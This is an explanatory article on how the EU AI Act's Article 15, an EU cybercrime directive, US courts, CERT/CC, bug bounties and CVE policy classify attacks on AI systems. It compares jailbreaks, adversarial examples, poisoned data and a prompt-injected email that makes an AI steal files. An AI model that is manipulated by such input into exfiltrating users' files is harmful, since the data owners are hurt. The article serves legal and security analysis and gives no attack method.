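Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to attempts by unauthorised people to change the systems' use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities" must, where appropriate, cover threats such as poisoned training data, poisoned components and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

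Strictly speaking, an adversarial example is an attack, and the vulnerability is the model's susceptibility to it. The EU's AI Act does not separate the two, and MITRE also finds them difficult to separate. The Act requires suppliers to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks, so EU legislators plainly did not think that a model's correct arithmetic excuses its supplier. Nobody knows how to build a model that no adversarial example can mislead, but a supplier could presumably comply without one, because the measures need only be proportionate to the risk.

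These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 15 also applies to fewer systems than its wording suggests. It covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant is usually not one. Cars are largely outside it too, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, although the authorities must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new ones. So although Article 15 names adversarial examples, it does not directly apply to a car that misreads an altered stop sign, the standard illustration of one.

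A separate EU law, a 2013 directive, covers attackers. It requires member states to punish serious cases of intentional access to an information system without right, if the attacker gained access "by infringing a security measure". This again raises the question of whether a trained refusal counts as a security measure. The AI Act's use of the term "adversarial example" does not resolve that question, because the Act concerns what suppliers must do.

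### One attack, several verdicts

These bodies give different answers largely because they decide different things. The table compares a jailbreak with an injected email that steals files.

| Who decides | What depends on it | Jailbreak | Injected email that steals files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Whether to warn the public | A vulnerability | A vulnerability, by its definition |
| A vendor's bug bounty | Who gets paid | Usually out of scope | Often in scope |
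| OpenAI's CVE policy | Which flaws get a public identifier | Excluded | In scope, but generally no identifier if the flaw is on its servers |
| US courts under the CFAA | Who is liable for hacking | Probably not unauthorised access | Probably unauthorised access |
| EU regulators under Article 15 | What a supplier must guard against | Relevant only if the system is high-risk | Relevant only if the system is high-risk |

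A company can refuse to give a jailbreak an identifier and still pay people to report it without contradicting itself, because the identifier helps customers track flaws and the payment encourages people to find them. A court can likewise find that a jailbreak is not a crime without implying that the model is secure. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made a similar point at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, explaining that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

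People can disagree even when they have the same rules and purpose in mind. CERT/CC's analysts did so over VU#425163, as did the members of the CVE working group who gave mixed answers to the group's survey. In both cases, they differed over whether a flaw that belongs to a whole technology can also be a vulnerability in a product.

Differences in classification also matter when one body relies on another's decision. US government agencies must fix "known" vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues explain that in practice these are the ones in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. If a vendor declines to assign a CVE identifier to a prompt injection and nobody else does, an agency may have no formal duty to act on it, even if the attack is serious.
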